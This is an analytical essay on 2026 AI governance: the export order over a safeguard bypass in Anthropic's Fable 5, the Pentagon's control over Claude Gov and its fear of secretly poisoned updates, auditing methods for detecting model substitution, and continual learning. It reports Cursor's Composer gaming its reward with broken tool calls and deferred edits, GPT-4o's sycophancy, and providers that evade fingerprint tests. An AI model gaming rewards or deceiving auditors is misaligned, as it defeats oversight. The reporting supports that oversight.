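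*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest version of the government's account, which comes from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks says that a partner trusted by both sides demonstrated the bypass, and the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic refused. According to Sacks, the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable, and the export order was a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

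Anthropic says that the bypass was narrow and revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. According to CEPA, a think tank, Anthropic also denies receiving any genuine request to cooperate before the 90-minute ultimatum.

Press reports support parts of both accounts. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, which fits Sacks's account. But Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading. Both reports could be true, since officials can make a sincere request based on weak evidence. Outsiders can't check much of this without the Commerce Department's letter and the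 Amazon report.

Anthropic published test results showing that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Every model it tested could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The tests also covered only the vulnerabilities in the report, so they don't show whether the same bypass would have worked for something worse. But if the results are right, the order removed only one of many ways to get this information.

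The US and UK governments tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Anthropic says that these and other testers spent thousands of hours testing and found no universal bypass. A narrower bypass still caused a crisis within three days, so pre-release testing was not enough.

The episode also shows why the threshold for intervening matters. Anthropic believes that no developer can currently make a model immune to every bypass, and that recalling models over narrow bypasses would essentially stop new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a bypass by how much it adds to what people can already do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A bypass that only let people do what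 they could already do with Kimi K2.7 would score low on the first measure. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, though a government would probably not want companies to set its threshold for an emergency order.

### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Rozenshtein thinks the order most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover some kinds of information as well as physical goods. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in California can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

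The legal difficulty is identifying what was being exported. The simplest answer would be the weights, but they stay on the server when somebody uses the model, so controlling their export would not affect ordinary users. It would affect foreign engineers at Anthropic, including some who might be needed to repair the safeguards.

The government could argue instead that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, such as information needed to operate hacking tools. That is a reasonable argument for blocking those answers. It would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

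The broadest argument is that any remote use of the model counts as an export. Regulators have not traditionally treated foreign use of American online software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The House probably would not have passed the bill if existing law clearly covered such use.

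Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues that the government chose export law because nothing else would have worked as quickly. It had reportedly first wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models for everybody, including Americans. But the president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production. No US agency can recall AI software the way the FDA can act against a medicine. Export law was available, but it distinguishes between people by nationality rather than by what they are likely to do, so the order as written would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while a French hospital's security team lost it.

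Anthropic chose to negotiate with the Commerce Department, so their dispute produced no court ruling. But HSF Kramer reports that Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its loss of access. Until a court or Congress settles the question, another administration could send a similar letter to another developer, which would have to decide within hours whether to obey.

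### An off switch without a filter

Anthropic withdrew two newly launched models within hours, on a Friday evening, from a service with hundreds of millions of users. This shows that a developer can shut down a model quickly if it runs its own service and is willing to comply.

However, the government had ordered an access control based on nationality, not a shutdown for everyone, and no such control existed. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States. Anthropic also could not see who was making requests through other companies' products. If LeaseLens, the invented legal app, had been using Fable 5, its requests would not have shown that the tenant asking about a deposit was in Boston on a student visa.

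Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need similar checks. With such checks, a future order might not have to cut off everybody. But very many people might then have to prove their nationality to use a chatbot, and app makers and resellers would have to pass the information along. That seems a heavy burden for a filter that is so bad at identifying dangerous users.

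Selecting by organisation was much easier. Mythos 5 had a short list of approved customers from the start, so the government could let some of them use it again while Fable 5 stayed off.

The order's scope is also a little puzzling. The reported bypass was a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, whose users had permission to work with fewer safeguards. Including Mythos 5 makes sense if the government was worried about foreigners using the underlying model at all. If it was worried only about the flaw, withdrawing Fable 5 would have been enough.

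The remedy left both products on the market. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that any answers that get through would lack the detail an attacker needs. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often, such as those from programmers doing routine debugging.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. Opus 4.8 may refuse some of these requests because of its own safeguards. If it answers, the arrangement is reassuring only to someone who accepts Anthropic's view that the information was never especially dangerous. A regulator who believed Sacks's account would need to check what happens to requests after they are blocked on Fable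 5.

The product that Anthropic withdrew in June returned in July with the same name but a different classifier, so the earlier tests no longer fully covered it. The government seems to have handled this well. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

Amazon knew about the bypass, the Commerce Department claimed the authority to act, and Anthropic could turn the models off. Amazon was not a neutral source, because it invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it. Its report may still be right, but these interests are a good reason to have someone independent check such a report before acting on it.

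Anthropic did not say in either announcement whether it had disabled Fable 5 on the cloud platforms itself or had asked the cloud companies to do it. The delay in restoring access there shows that turning a model back on for one group of customers doesn't turn it on for all of them. Future orders, and the notices that end them, should therefore list the access routes they cover.

Customers also had other models to turn to. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, the day after the order. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe these announcements as responses to the order. That may be true of their timing and marketing, but models like these take much longer than a day or two to train. They would have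 existed without the order, which gave customers a reason to consider them.

### Who controls Claude on military networks

A week before the June order, the White House set out a rule for the government's own AI in a national security memorandum. The memorandum, quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which their missions depend. They must also ensure that no company can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The administration wanted to be able to have a model turned off for the public while preventing suppliers from turning one off for the military. These aims are compatible because the government would decide in both cases, but a developer could not satisfy the memorandum if it kept a universal kill switch that also worked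 on military copies.

The memorandum came after months of conflict with Anthropic. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Claude Gov, a version of the model, since March 2025. That autumn, it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a "supply chain risk". The label is for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or subvert a sensitive system.

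The official justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon was crossing one of the company's red lines. If that were possible, it would be a serious objection to using Claude in a war.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed account of who controls what. The account relies heavily on a sworn statement by Anthropic's head of public sector, so it isn't an independent technical inspection. But the government had strong reason to contest the statement and offered no evidence against it.

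Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and the military uses it through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. After the handover, Anthropic can't access, change or shut down the model, and can't see what people ask it. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. In practice, presumably only the Pentagon and the companies running the model for it can switch it off.

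Updates need the Pentagon's approval. A delivered model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't send it a small patch, so it has to train a new model to replace the old one. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model, partly with prompts that resemble its intended work, and the Pentagon decides whether to deploy it. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback but does not supervise the tests.

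Anthropic's two remaining restrictions were therefore only contractual. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to phone them if it wanted an exception. A commander would understandably dislike this. But if Anthropic had refused over the phone, Claude would have kept working, and the company's remedy would have been to complain about a breach of contract.

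The government also pointed to an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some staff requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which has safeguards that can intervene during use. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to correct the problem. The incident shows that a supplier's safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic could interfere with Claude Gov, which ran under different arrangements.

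### From an off switch to a poisoned update

The government's argument changed during the lawsuit. In a declaration dated March 17, Michael said that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A second declaration a week later dropped this claim and discussed only the risks of updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that the Pentagon's true concern was that Anthropic might supply a new version it had secretly "poisoned", rather than real-time access.

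This argument is stronger, because new versions are the only thing Anthropic still supplies. But the court was not persuaded, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model and tests it first, and the government had produced no evidence that the tests would miss a planted flaw. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier, as a technology, than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

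The court was probably right about the evidence, but the general worry is reasonable. Testers can only see how a model behaves on the prompts they try, so they could miss a flaw that appears only after a rare phrase. The right to refuse an update doesn't help the Pentagon understand it. The Pentagon could avoid the risk by keeping the old model indefinitely, but it would miss improvements and repairs. Replacing Anthropic would not solve the problem either, since the next supplier's models would need the same tests.

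The Pentagon's own decision to stop using Claude also shows how slow a withdrawal can be. In early March, it gave its departments up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Some civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management announced an immediate block, and the Department of Homeland Security prepared to block Anthropic's tools with its firewall. The Pentagon allowed more time partly because Trump had given it six months, but defence contractors had also built Claude into their own products to varying degrees. Trade associations told the court that some companies would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government, which takes much longer than turning off a model.

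### Where the litigation stands

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief. The company had to challenge the two designations in separate courts, and the results so far conflict.

In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The judge found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue was also meant for covert sabotage, not for a supplier that openly refuses a contract term. The ruling stops the government from using this designation, and the wider ban that came with it, to drive Anthropic out of federal work, but it doesn't oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was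 likely.

The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which in April declined to suspend the designation while it considered the matter. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the court asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, including through updates. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges seemed more interested in the nature of the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Katsas's concern that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Rao's description of it as "a fundamental black box". Judge Henderson thought Hegseth had gone much too far.

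The court ruled two to one against Anthropic on September 25. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In the summary given in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that the defense secretary is responsible for balancing the risks of new technology. If the courts keep to this approach, the Pentagon may be able to exclude a supplier because its model is unpredictable and trust has been lost, without showing that the supplier can interfere with a running model.

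Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems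 under one law, even though a judge has rejected its use of the other.

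## Measurements of commercial AI services: can outsiders tell what is running?

The Pentagon knows which version of Claude it has because nobody can install a new one without its approval. Almost everyone else sends a request naming a model to a company's server and gets text back. The maker of LeaseLens, the invented legal app, can't see the weights that produced the text, and neither can a regulator investigating a complaint about the app. They have only the model's name, its answers and whatever the provider chooses to announce.

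Researchers have found that an outsider can often tell from a service's answers alone, for less than a dollar, that the service has changed or is not running the model its provider claims. It is much harder to tell what changed or whether the change matters.

### What a version name promises

Some version names are aliases that a company can point to a newer model without any change to the customer's code. Even a fixed name covers only part of the service. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model ID, but that promise doesn't cover the router or the safety classifiers.

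Users can infer less from model names in consumer apps. GPT-4o received five major updates in ChatGPT in about a year, each involving new training, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). All kept the same name. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. After that update caused serious problems, the company promised to tell users about changes to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and to explain their known limitations. Such notice does not let users stay on the version they had.

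A version's name can also come to refer to a different model when the company retires that version, because requests for it can go to another model instead of failing. On January 29, 2026, the cloud company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement as an entirely different model. Together AI recorded the redirection in its public changelog, but an app set to request the exact old version would have automatically started receiving answers from a newer model twice the size. For anything assessed for safety, a failed request seems better than a silent substitution, because the app's maker will at least notice the failure.

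### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model picks its words partly at random, so two different answers to the same question may come from the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares sets of answers. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted reference copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

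Their preferred test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they match. It then combines three averages:

similarity within the reference set + similarity within the service's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

If the same model produced both sets, an answer should resemble the answers in the other set about as much as those in its own, and the result should be close to zero.

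Suppose the tester asks when a landlord may keep a deposit, and collects two four-word answers from each side. The reference model answers "Only for unpaid rent" and "Only for unpaid bills", which match in three positions. The service answers "Yes for any reason" and "Yes for any damage", which also match in three. An answer from one side matches an answer from the other only in the word "for". The result is:

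3 + 3 − (2 × 1) = 4

If the service had instead answered "Only for unpaid rent" and "Only for serious damage", those two answers would match each other in two positions, and the average match between the sides would be 2.75. The result would be 3 + 2 − 5.5 = −0.5, which is much closer to zero.

To judge whether 4 is large, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers, deal them into two new sets and recalculate the result. There are three ways to divide four answers into pairs. The real division gives 4 and the other two give −2. But the real division would give the highest result a third of the time by chance, so four answers are too few to show a difference. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used about 250 answers from each side, ten for each of 25 prompts.

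They first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. Some alterations used quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to make a model cheaper to run. Others added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. The test had a median detection rate of 77.4%, with a 5% false alarm rate. A harder version of the test compared characters instead of tokens. It always detected when one model was substituted for another, except within the Llama family, where the detection rate could fall to about 75%. It was much worse at detecting a move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, a mild and very common form of rounding.

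In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each being one model as served by one company. They covered nine companies and four Llama models, whose weights Meta publishes, so the researchers could run the reference copies themselves. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's weights. All of Perplexity's failed, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. Even on the most expensive endpoint, each test cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that the company did not see the results before publication.)

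A failed test shows that customers were not getting quite what the name suggested, but it doesn't prove dishonesty, because a watermark or a badly implemented setting can also change the answers. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would alter a model's output.

The method is harder to apply to closed models because it needs a reference. An outsider can compare a reseller's service with OpenAI's own, or OpenAI's service today with its service last month. Without the weights, they can't compare OpenAI's service with the model OpenAI tested before release, which is probably the comparison a regulator would most want.

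### Watching a service for changes

Early studies of change over time compared scores on fixed sets of questions. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports that they showed substantial shifts in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour. Many people at the time took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

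Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, replied that a change in behaviour is not the same as a loss of ability. For example, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, but the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the study counted those programs as failures even though the code inside may have been just as good. This is a convincing reply to the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but the change could still have broken a company's software if it ran the code automatically.

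The study also compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different, so it was not evidence of secret changes. Looking for those requires repeatedly testing the model offered under a single name, which is expensive to do with question sets. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a far cheaper method. It sends a model the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with log probabilities, which express the probability the model assigned to each possible token. These numbers vary even when nobody has changed anything, partly because a server processes each request alongside a different group of others, so the method averages several readings and uses the same shuffling procedure as before. In laboratory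 tests, it could detect a single step of additional training. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues.

They monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, where customers might expect the most stability. OpenAI's own 19 endpoints showed no changes. At the average rate across all providers, they would have shown about six, so this is decent evidence that OpenAI kept its promise of fixed versions on those endpoints. But GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud showed a suspected change, while a dated version on OpenAI's own service showed none over the same months. A developer's promise may not tell customers much about what they will get through another company.

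The main drawback of methods that use log probabilities is that only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for AI models, supplied them. In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues published a method that needs only the text. It looks for very short prompts to which the model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two words. A slight change to the model makes one word more likely, and the other stops appearing. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including one in which Together AI redirected the Mistral model. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint a year.

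These were mostly cheap models. The method also requires access to the first word the model generates, so it failed on two Amazon endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. Many of the most capable commercial models reason before answering and don't show all of their reasoning, so they may be the hardest to monitor this way.

### Checking resellers

A reseller can charge for an expensive model and run a cheaper one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. These services often operate in countries where the developer does not sell. The researchers found 17 of them, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed before the paper was finished. A regulator enforcing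 a rule against these services would struggle even to find who was responsible.

The researchers tested eight models on each of three services. Their fingerprinting tool sends a chosen set of questions and compares the answers with a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. In a trial on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of those running the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, false alarms would account for fewer than one of the eleven mismatches on average.

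Some of the mismatches looked like cost-cutting. Two services selling GPT-5 seemed to be running something much closer to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But two that sold Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to supply the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one that sold GPT-5 mini appeared to supply the full GPT-5. Those substitutions could easily result from careless routing. The researchers do not claim to know what the operators intended.

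The fingerprinting tool correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, yet the resold versions scored only about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with about 84% for the official version. On a legal test, they scored at least 40 percentage points lower. Zhang and colleagues could not determine why. Perhaps the services limited how long the model could reason, or mishandled its answers. If LeaseLens bought from one of these services, a fingerprint test would confirm that it was getting the right model, even though the tenant would be getting much worse legal advice.

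Resold versions of a model can also mislead safety researchers. In one attack designed to get past a model's refusals, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the resold versions scored about 0.67. Someone who tested only a resold version would have underestimated the risk from the official model.

Newer methods are better suited to this kind of checking. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's service with the developer's official one, so it works for closed models too. It fingerprints a model using questions at the edge of what the model knows. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in the 16 honest comparisons.

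### When only some requests go elsewhere

A provider trying to avoid detection would send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which is harder to detect. An honest provider may use its own temperature setting (which controls how random the answers are) or add its own system prompt, so a fair test has to tolerate some variation. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measured how much that tolerance weakens detection. When 10% of requests went to a substitute, adapted versions of two earlier tests never detected it in the main short-answer trials of 200 requests. One was the test by Gao and colleagues. The other came from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which checks how each of the service's answers ranks among many answers from a local copy of the model.

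The company's own method scores each answer by how unlikely the claimed model would be to produce it. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for that shift and then counts the answers that still look very unlikely. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials, and wrongly flagged at most 6.9% of audits at any of 26 honest endpoints. A test of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees. The tester also needs the claimed model's weights and a few minutes on a suitable chip.

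These are good results, though they come from a company evaluating its own invention. Detection was weaker when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, falling to 33% for short answers. For longer answers, it was 69% when one provider served the older release and zero when the developer's own platform did. The way a company serves a model can therefore hide a substitution completely. A reseller that diverts every request to a cheap model is now likely to be caught by anyone who checks, but one that diverts a twentieth of requests to the previous release will often go undetected.

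### Faults that developers were slow to see

Developers have far better access than any outside tester, so their incident reports give a rough idea of how hard the problem is. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

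Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the model to everyone and realised by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

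The problem therefore lasted about five days from the start of the release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's audience as 500 million people a week, which is an upper limit on the number exposed. Only OpenAI could reverse the update. It had kept the earlier version and could restore it quickly, which is encouraging for rollback. Outside testing looks less promising, because a statistical comparison would probably have shown that the model had changed, but not that it was encouraging people to make bad decisions.

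Anthropic took much longer to deal with a set of faults that did not involve the weights. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping bugs. The first began on August 5, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for very long documents. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine load-balancing change made it worse. In the worst hour, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the episode.

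The other two bugs came from changes on August 25 and 26 to the software that runs Claude on Google's TPU chips. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes discarded the most likely next word, because of a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. Anthropic also runs Claude on Nvidia's and Amazon's chips, so how well the same model worked could depend on which machine ran it.

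Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. The two TPU bugs affected neither platform. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. It deployed a fix for the routing on September 4, but the fix was still reaching Bedrock when the company published its report, so some of Amazon's customers had to wait longer than Anthropic's own.

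The delay was partly due to Anthropic's limits on when its engineers may read users' conversations, which made it harder to find examples of the bugs. Its tests also missed the problem because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If a regulator sought faster detection by giving more staff access to conversations, it would reduce users' privacy to some extent.

Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the live service, but those did not prevent the Claude Code faults of spring 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that the company had lowered the tool's reasoning effort because some users were waiting a very long time for answers, and that it took more than a month to reverse the change. InfoQ (2026) explains that Anthropic's staff had been using builds of the tool that differed from the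 public version. Anthropic now says that more of its staff will use the public version and that it will release changes gradually.

In this case, an outsider, Stella Laurenzo, found useful evidence by analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing almost 235,000 tool uses. The analysis showed the model doing less research before editing code and reasoning less deeply. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's report doesn't confirm every claim, but the symptoms match closely. Testing the model's identity would not have helped, because the right model was running throughout. The faults were in the product as a whole, and Laurenzo had records of it doing real work.

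Public notices usually contain less than this. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced that the company was investigating a possible problem and listed three affected parts of its API. This first notice gave no cause, which is reasonable in the first few minutes of an incident, but customers could not tell from it whether to suspect the weights, the routing or the chips, or whether switching to another cloud platform would help.

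### What a sample of answers can miss

The August 2025 routing fault shows that a sample can easily miss a real problem. When the fault affected 0.8% of requests, a test of 200 requests would have included one or two misrouted answers on average, too few to stand out. On Bedrock, the same test would have had only a 30% chance of including any, even at the fault's peak. A deliberately planted flaw, like the one the Pentagon's lawyers worried about, could be even harder to find, however many ordinary prompts the tester sent.

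Two honest testers can also get different results. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server would probably keep returning to it, while another user had no trouble. Companies also create such differences deliberately, by trying an update on a small group of users or by having a chatbot remember past conversations. A regulator testing from one new account learns what new accounts receive, but it would need a long-standing user's records and permission to learn what that user receives.

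Sensitive tests have the opposite problem of flagging changes that don't matter. One of the suspected changes in the 2025 monitoring study probably affected only how the provider converted tokens into text, because the underlying probabilities had stayed the same. A regulator is unlikely to have enough staff to open an inquiry into every such alarm. It could use cheap monitoring to decide when to run a larger set of tests on the behaviour it cares about, such as whether a model still refuses to help with a cyberattack.

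Testing is harder if the provider is trying to deceive the tester. A service that recognised the letter "x" as a test could send those requests to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Testers can use prompts that look like ordinary traffic, but this costs more. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research showing that a provider can train a weaker model to pass fingerprint tests. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, also treats a company that lies about which model it is running as a threat that regulators must plan for. Cryptographic or hardware proof of the model's identity would be a more direct answer if it were practical.

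For now, an outsider who detects a change has to ask the provider what changed. Chauvin and colleagues asked in summer 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A regulator with the legal power to demand an answer could learn much more after running the same 14-cent test, provided the company had kept a record of what it was running.

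## Experiments on models that keep learning after release

Outside testers can often tell that a model has changed, but they need time to find out how. They may have very little time when a model learns from its users, because the next version can arrive within hours. Researchers have therefore begun to measure whether safety behaviour survives repeated updates, and to look for ways to evaluate a model so that the results still apply to later versions.

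### How a model learns from use

A language model with fixed weights learns nothing lasting from a conversation. In continual learning, the operator trains the model on its conversations with users. The operator records what users did with the model's answers, gives each outcome a score called a reward, and calculates which small changes to the weights would have made high-scoring answers more likely. It then applies those changes, serves the new weights and repeats the process.

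Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, is a simple example. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a chance p of being accepted, the average reward for showing it is:

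0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore raises the expected reward only if the chance that the user accepts it is above 25%. Training pushes the weights towards this rule, although nobody writes it into the software.

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers measure by repeating earlier tests. If a model scores 80% on tenancy questions just after training on them, and 65% after later training on tax law, it has lost 15 points.

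*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) used this kind of measurement to compare eight methods for teaching Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, tool use, then financial questions, then biology. One method rewrote the model's instructions and left its weights unchanged. The model's financial score rose by almost 40%, then fell nearly all the way back during the biology stage. Another method retrained the weights but kept each new version's answers close to the previous version's, and the model finished at or above its starting score on all three subjects. So whether the weights change doesn't by itself determine whether a system forgets.

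Memory is a separate matter, because it leaves the weights alone and an operator can simply delete a bad note.

### What is in commercial use

Cursor has the best-documented commercial systems. In September 2025, Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. Cursor later released new checkpoints of Composer, its larger programming model, as often as every five hours.

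*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains why Cursor updates its Composer model so quickly. Real-time reinforcement learning works best on data produced by the current version, and data from older versions makes it more likely to reinforce a behavior past the point where it helps. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from real sessions. Before release, Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its own tests and holds it back if it has become significantly worse. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

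Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor was tracking the number of edits, so it noticed the decline and changed the reward. The company's account covers coding performance and user satisfaction, but not whether Composer's refusals of dangerous requests changed over the same period.

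Cursor built a later version of Composer, Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Any safety tests of Kimi K2.5 therefore cover only the model Cursor started with and not the one its customers use.

Other companies want to sell this kind of learning as a service. AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026) reports a talk by Ronak Malde, founder of the start-up Trajectory, whose early customers include Harvey, a maker of legal software. Malde calls the current practice "pseudo-continual" because data arrives continuously but training still happens in offline batches, after which someone uploads the new model. Malde thinks a complete system for immediate learning is still far away. In late 2026, continual learning is in commercial use, but mostly in specialised products, and the largest general-purpose models are still frozen between releases.

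### Evaluations that lose their object

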